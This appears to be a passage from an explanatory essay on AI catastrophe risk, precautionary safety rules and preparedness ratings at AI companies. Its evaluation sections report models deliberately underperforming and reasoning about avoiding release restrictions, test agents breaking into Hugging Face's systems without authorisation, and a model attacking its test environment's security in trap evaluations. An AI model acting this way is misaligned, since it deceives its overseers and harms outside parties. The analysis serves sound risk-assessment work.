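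A good record on such questions is evidence that someone understands how quickly AI is improving, but it is much weaker evidence about whether highly capable AI would kill people, which is where many forecasters disagree. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be possible to prove or disprove. Nobody can prove or disprove a 10% chance of extinction, but researchers can test some of the steps that would lead to extinction. In the same article, the computer scientist Eric Xing doubts that an AI system could easily get a deadly virus made, because so many laboratory steps have to go right. Experiments could measure how much AI helps with those steps.

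### Chances that depend on the response

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, takes the danger seriously but refuses to give a "probability of doom". He thinks the phrase is badly misleading because the outcome depends on what people choose to do. Some choices would make a catastrophe almost inevitable, and others extremely unlikely. He was frustrated to hear people at AI companies talk about this probability as if it were fixed, when their own decisions could change it.

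The break-even formula requires the chance of harm without precautions, so a forecaster who expects people to take precautions against AI will give too low a figure. The same problem arose with child abductions, which may be rare partly because parents guard their children so closely.

AI forecasters seem to account for future precautions in their estimates. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel doubted that an AI catastrophe would kill 10% of humanity because they expected smaller disasters to make governments act first. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If governments treated the panel's low estimates as a reason to do nothing, they would remove one reason the estimates were low.

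Optimists quoted by the Los Angeles Times point out that people dealt with the Y2K computer bug and other predicted disasters as the problems emerged. Nielsen notes that the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, largely dealt with the hole in the ozone layer. These cases are good evidence that people can respond to a danger in time, but not that they would have been safe without responding.

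Forecasters can answer Nielsen by giving a separate estimate for each policy. The panel's slow and rapid scenarios partly do this, but the gap between 2% and 10% does not measure the effect of slowing AI through policy. A world in which progress is slow because the technology is difficult may differ in many ways from one in which governments have slowed it. Forecasters also have no obvious baseline against which to compare policies. As a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out, one can estimate the danger from asteroids if nobody tries to deflect them, but companies always try to make AI controllable to some extent, because customers want products that follow instructions.

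### Policies for high and low risk

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and useful even if the danger is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they call unnecessary and likely to increase the danger. Another of their readers objected that if nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that a good policy should also work if the danger is high.

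Narayanan and Kapoor answer part of this by placing the burden of proof on those who want to restrict other people's freedom. Like Price, Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, places it on the other side. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he thinks that because the stakes are so high, people need very strong evidence before concluding that there is nothing to worry about. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's later argument that governments can set "speculative" risks apart and give them a low priority.

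Narayanan and Kapoor are right that governments owe people an explanation when they restrict them. But people who might die in a catastrophe haven't agreed to that risk either, so an appeal to freedom doesn't clearly favour the developers. It is more useful to ask what people would lose under each policy and how great the danger would have to be to justify that loss.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI catastrophe would kill 800 million people, and count each death as a loss of $1 million, which makes $800 trillion. A scheme for inspecting AI systems costs $1 billion. It saves $800 million by finding ordinary faults, and removes 1% of the danger of catastrophe. The break-even probability is then

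($1 billion − $800 million) ÷ (0.01 × $800 trillion) = 1 in 40,000

The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is about 150 times this. Even if they overestimated the danger a hundredfold, the scheme would be worth its cost. It still fails Narayanan and Kapoor's test, because it loses money if the danger is negligible. A precaution passes their test only if it would be worthwhile for other reasons, so in practice the danger is given no weight.

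A policy can also pass the test and be far too weak. In September 2026, California's governor signed a bill that creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to the Los Angeles Times. Better audits may well be worth having whether the danger is high or low, but a registry would hardly be enough if the chance of catastrophe were 10%.

Much more expensive policies can't avoid the dispute about probabilities. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI until a federal regulator sets safety rules. Suppose a ban cost $20 trillion in lost benefits and halved the danger. Its break-even probability would be

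$20 trillion ÷ (0.5 × $800 trillion) = 5%

The 5% figure falls between the expert panel's estimates for slow and rapid progress, and nobody has good enough evidence to say whether the true figure is higher or lower. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. That is a sign of serious concern, but the drawbacks of slowing down could be very different from those of stopping.

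The calculation also assumes that a ban would reduce the danger. If a ban merely moved the work to less careful developers, it might increase the danger, and then no probability of catastrophe would justify it. Cowen's argument about China and Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions would increase the danger both challenge this assumption. Governments may be able to learn more about the effects of a ban than about the chance of extinction, for example by studying whether companies move when one country regulates them.

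Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to respond faster to new evidence. This would let officials put off the most expensive measures until there are clearer signs of danger. But Bengio points out that laws, regulators and treaties take years or decades to set up, and that nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive. Officials who plan to act on a warning sign would therefore have to do much of the legal and technical work before they see one.

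## How AI developers act on dangers they cannot rule out

Some AI companies have adopted a rule that doesn't depend on the disputed probability of an AI catastrophe. The cannot-rule-out rule requires safeguards unless somebody has shown that a danger is absent. Anthropic and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, have applied it to several new models, usually without knowing whether they were dangerous.

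### How the rule works

An AI company first names a capability threshold, an ability that would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes one such threshold, the ability to give people with basic scientific training significant help in making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company tests each new model for that ability. If the tests show that the model clearly lacks it, ordinary safeguards are enough. If the tests show that the model has it, or are inconclusive, the company has to add stronger safeguards. Anthropic's policy requires them even when the company has "not yet determined" that a model is far enough below the threshold.

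The rule replaces a probability with a burden of proof. A walker who followed it would take a taxi unless somebody showed that the stranger was harmless, and since in practice nobody could, the walker would take one every night. The rule works better for AI models because tests can sometimes show that a model is incapable of something. For example, a model that can't break into a badly protected website is very unlikely to break into a well-protected one. The rule is also less demanding than the strong precautionary principle, since the company has to show only what a model can't do, and if it can't show this, it must add safeguards rather than abandon the model.

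Probabilities still matter, because they determine whether the rule is sensible. Suppose, with invented figures, that stronger safeguards cost $100 million a year and halve the danger of an attack that would do $1 trillion of harm. The break-even probability is

$100 million ÷ (0.5 × $1 trillion) = 1 in 5,000 a year

Tests of AI models can seldom show convincingly that the probability of an attack is below that threshold, so the company should add the safeguards. But if the precaution were a halt costing $50 billion, the threshold would be 10%, and being unable to rule out the danger would be a poor reason to halt.

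Tests also cannot rule out an ability completely. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes its test results as a lower bound, because better prompting or further training might reveal abilities the testers missed. A model may also do badly on purpose. Apollo Research, an outside group, tested a later OpenAI model and found that it sometimes underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, and sometimes reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its release. A company that says it has ruled out an ability has therefore judged the remaining chance that the model has it small enough to accept, usually without saying how small that chance is.

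### Precautionary ratings in biology

Anthropic first used the rule to activate stronger safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had judged the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below the weapons threshold. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the relevant tests, and some outside testers said it behaved differently from any model they had tried, but Anthropic still didn't know whether the model had crossed the threshold. It released Opus 4 under the stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), and said it might remove them if later tests showed they were unnecessary. Anthropic did rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4, for Opus 4, and found that Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, did not come close to the threshold.

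Under ASL-3, Anthropic added classifiers, programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow range of information about weapons. Anthropic expected them to use a moderate amount of extra computing power and sometimes to block harmless requests. Organisations with a legitimate need could apply for exemptions. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run the model without safeguards. Some limit how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, so that copying the weights would take longer and staff would have more time to notice.

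Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, as "High" in biology. The threshold for this rating is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in causing severe biological harm. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this. According to Fortune (2025), the safeguards included refusing requests that might be meant to help make a bioweapon and flagging suspicious ones for experts to review. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same precautionary rating when it released the model.

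*Risky Business*, from NTI, an organisation that works on biological and nuclear threats, called the High rating of ChatGPT agent a "significant step". AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* was more critical, noting that the system performed similarly to earlier models such as o3. OpenAI had released o3 three months earlier without a High rating. Either o3 should have had the same precautions, or OpenAI based the new rating on something besides test scores, such as the new system's ability to act on the web.

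### From "High" to "Critical" in cybersecurity

The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced security flaws, carrying out an attack from beginning to end, and doing so consistently. OpenAI chose a test for each skill. A model that fails any of the tests presumably can't cause this kind of harm, but a model that passes all three may still be unable to, because the tests are easier than attacking a well-defended network. Passing is therefore "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating.

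An invented example shows what such tests can establish. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has the dangerous ability, that every model with the ability passes all three tests, and that one in five models without it also passes them all. Then

chance that a model which passes has the ability = 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = about 36%

If the assumptions are right, a model that fails any of the tests doesn't have the ability. The tests are much better at showing that a model lacks the ability than at showing that it has it, which suits a rule that puts the burden of proof on the company.

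In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to pass all three. It completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with eight for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. But it solved none of the multi-stage attacks in a separate test by the security company Irregular, which suggested that it was less dangerous. That result would have been a good argument for leaving the safeguards off if OpenAI had required proof of danger, but it made no difference under the cannot-rule-out rule.

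People can easily mistake a precautionary rating for a finding about what a model can do. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. In the system card, however, OpenAI says only that it could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

Because of the rating, OpenAI uses automated monitors to send high-risk requests to a less capable model, according to its *Cyber Safety*. OpenAI expected this to affect only a very small share of traffic. People who often use the riskier functions must verify their identity to keep access.

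OpenAI's next threshold, "Critical", covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra, a model then unreleased. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did with tools.

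These precautions were far more burdensome than the earlier ones. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It estimated that monitoring increased the computing power used by the monitored work by roughly 20%. Some of these steps were also a response to a break-in by other OpenAI models, so Astra's rating doesn't account for the whole burden.

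OpenAI's monitoring follows the same rule on a smaller scale. If the system detects what is probably a serious security violation, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

By 1 September, further tests had settled the question, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the model Critical. Astra had scored perfectly on a test of exploiting known flaws, but it might have seen some answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. While taking it, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate assessment by experts, it worked out how to take control of a computer through a well-protected browser.

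OpenAI planned to release Astra anyway because it judged the new safeguards sufficient, but it would at first limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

### A trial with 153 novices

The biology ratings depend heavily on written tests. On one set of questions about problems in virology experiments, every OpenAI model listed in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card scored above the median expert's 22.1%. But a good written answer may be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

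Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps such people with practical work. In summer 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading AI models without safety classifiers, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Nobody gave the participants scientific instructions.

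The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus). Very few did, so Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
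| Estimated effect on the core sequence | – | – | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| Estimated effect on a typical task | – | – | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

A ratio of 1.42 means that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The interval includes both a modest reduction in success and an increase of more than two and a half times. Other results suggest some benefit, since more people in the AI group than in the other group reached 21 of the 22 stages of the work that Hong and colleagues monitored. Yet both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and the models' suggestions of DNA sequences or materials were often wrong.

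The trial neither shows nor rules out that AI gives novices dangerous help. The group without AI did slightly better on the main measure, but chance could easily explain the difference. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group to complete the sequence, but far fewer did. At that lower rate, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant difference even if AI had doubled the odds of success.

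The ratio is also only one part of the threat. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten people a year try to make a dangerous virus and each has a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding without AI. Then

yearly chance with AI = 10 × 1/10,000 × 1.42 = about 1 in 700

The chance would be about one in 1,350 at one end of the interval and one in 380 at the other. But if AI also persuaded ten times as many people to try, the first figure would rise to about one in 70. The trial could not measure whether AI would persuade more people to try, because everyone in it had been asked to. Real attackers would also have to set up a laboratory and obtain materials, which the researchers provided.

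Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that advanced AI could do. They used models from mid-2025, and both the models and people's skill in using them may improve. Under the cannot-rule-out rule, the trial is therefore no reason to remove the safeguards, although it would not justify introducing them if their supporters had to prove the danger.

### Break-ins by AI agents

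One threat had its first recorded case in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI agents being tested on their ability to develop cyberattacks broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had authorised them to attack another company.

After the break-in, nobody could reasonably claim that AI agents never make unauthorised attacks on outside systems, so the lower end of the probability range rose above zero. Companies could also study the break-in. OpenAI used the hardest tasks from the same evaluation to build traps that gave a model the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did.

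That is good evidence that Astra is less inclined to break the rules under these conditions. But by the rule of three, even if Astra attempted no attacks in 100 such tests, it could still attempt one in up to 3% of similar tasks. At that rate, a company that ran 10,000 of them might see 300 attempts.

The record is much less useful for estimating how often break-ins will happen in general. Calculating a base rate would require knowing how many similar runs ended without a break-in. The conditions were also unusual, because the agents had been told to develop attacks. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the incident, and it has since strengthened its test environments. That could make future break-ins rarer, but more capable models could make them more common.

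The record is even less useful for estimating the chance of larger harms. Taking over a power grid or killing large numbers of people would require many further steps, and an attack on one company doesn't show how likely an AI system is to attempt them or to succeed. The break-ins are a good reason to isolate agents during tests, but they can't settle the dispute over the chance of human extinction.

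### Companies that judge themselves

The people who decide whether a model is dangerous work for the company that wants to sell it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group and the company's leaders review the evidence. The company also chooses the tests and interprets vague terms such as "meaningfully help". It publishes only a summary of its reports on safeguards, because some details could help attackers. *ChatGPT Agent* says OpenAI's security standard is so vague that a claim to have met it is "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

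The companies can reply that outsiders do take part. Irregular and Apollo Research tested GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said it would work with government agencies to test Astra, and Anthropic pays people who find ways around its classifiers. The precautionary ratings also created burdens that the companies could have avoided by interpreting the evidence more favourably.

Outside testers supply evidence, but the company still makes the decision. The ratings also don't show how many dangerous models a company has wrongly cleared. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* describes GPT-5.2-Codex as very capable in cybersecurity but below High. OpenAI later explained that the model had not been consistent enough. On its consistency test, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%, a difference of about one problem in 34. A model's rating can therefore depend heavily on where the company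 sets the pass mark, which is a good reason for someone outside the company to set it.

### Competition

A company that pauses to add safeguards may fall behind others that don't. In a hypothetical case with four equally advanced companies, a pause would cost one of them $1 billion and remove a quarter of the danger of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm. The company itself would bear only 1% of that harm, or $10 billion.

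break-even probability for society = $1 billion ÷ (0.25 × $1 trillion) = 1 in 250

break-even probability for the company = $1 billion ÷ (0.25 × $10 billion) = 40%

At any probability between these two thresholds, the pause is worthwhile for society but not for the company. If the other three companies speed up to take its customers, the pause removes less than a quarter of the danger, so both thresholds rise.

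In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. One could argue that a pause by one company achieves little if less careful companies continue. But each company can make the same argument about the others, and if they all do, none of them pauses.

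Competition doesn't always keep AI companies from slowing down. OpenAI slowed its training in August 2026 and reported "great cost and delays" to its research. That pause lasted weeks and followed an embarrassing break-in, so it is weak evidence of what a company would do if safety required it to stop for a year. A law that applied to every company would remove much of the disadvantage of stopping, although competitors in other countries might still continue.

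### Repeated false alarms

Companies that take precautions whenever they cannot rule out a danger will often take them against models that turn out to be harmless. OpenAI has gone further, planning as though each new model could reach the "High" level of cybersecurity capability in its Preparedness Framework. People may come to ignore warnings about such models if no harm seems to follow.

Scott Alexander argued against dismissing warnings because earlier ones were not followed by harm, in Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. He imagines a doctor who warns a patient that an experimental drug may be unsafe. The patient takes 100 milligrams and is fine, but the doctor still warns against taking more. The patient takes 250 and then 500 milligrams, concludes that the doctor is a fraud, and dies after taking 1,000. The doctor was right to warn the patient each time,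 because every drug is poisonous at some dose and nobody knew what that dose was for this one. Alexander thinks the same is true of AI, which he expects to become dangerous at some level of ability.

How much trust a warning should lose depends on the probability behind it. Suppose we give even odds to two theories, one on which each step carries a 2% chance of disaster and one on which there is no danger. After three safe steps,

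chance that the first theory is right = 0.98³ ÷ (0.98³ + 1) = about 48.5%

The safe steps have hardly changed the probability of the first theory. If that theory had given a 50% chance of disaster at each step, its probability would have fallen to about 11%. Alexander also accepts that some repeated warnings deserve less patience. For example, someone who predicts before every election that the winner will become a dictator can't defend the prediction by saying that the danger must eventually arrive.

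Readers of Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten asked when a person who wrongly believes that something is inevitable should give up. One gave the example of someone who is 99% sure that an event will happen on one of the next 1,000 days, with each day equally likely. After one day without the event, that person should be almost as confident as before, but after 990 such days the chance that it will ever happen is only about 50%. Another reader pointed out that this is harder to apply to AI, because it isn't clear whether to count years, computing power or something else. Others objected that Alexander assumes AI will eventually become dangerous, which is the point in dispute. His argument is sound against people who treat a few uneventful releases as proof of safety, but someone can accept his arithmetic and still doubt that AI will ever be dangerous.

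The cannot-rule-out rule makes such disputes harder to settle, because Alexander's calculation needs a probability and the rule doesn't provide one. Later tests can't show that a company was wrong to say it couldn't rule something out. If the company gave each rating a probability and later reported its findings, other people could check its judgment. Suppose it put a 30% chance on each of ten independent models having a dangerous ability, and later tests found that none did. If its estimates had been right, the chance of that result would have been 0.7^10, or about 3%, so people would have good reason to think it exaggerates.

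The absence of attacks can't settle the question in the same way, because the safeguards may have prevented them. Testing the models' abilities is a better check. In Astra's case, tests confirmed a suspicion in 25 days. But such tests also carry some danger, and the break-in at Hugging Face began during one.
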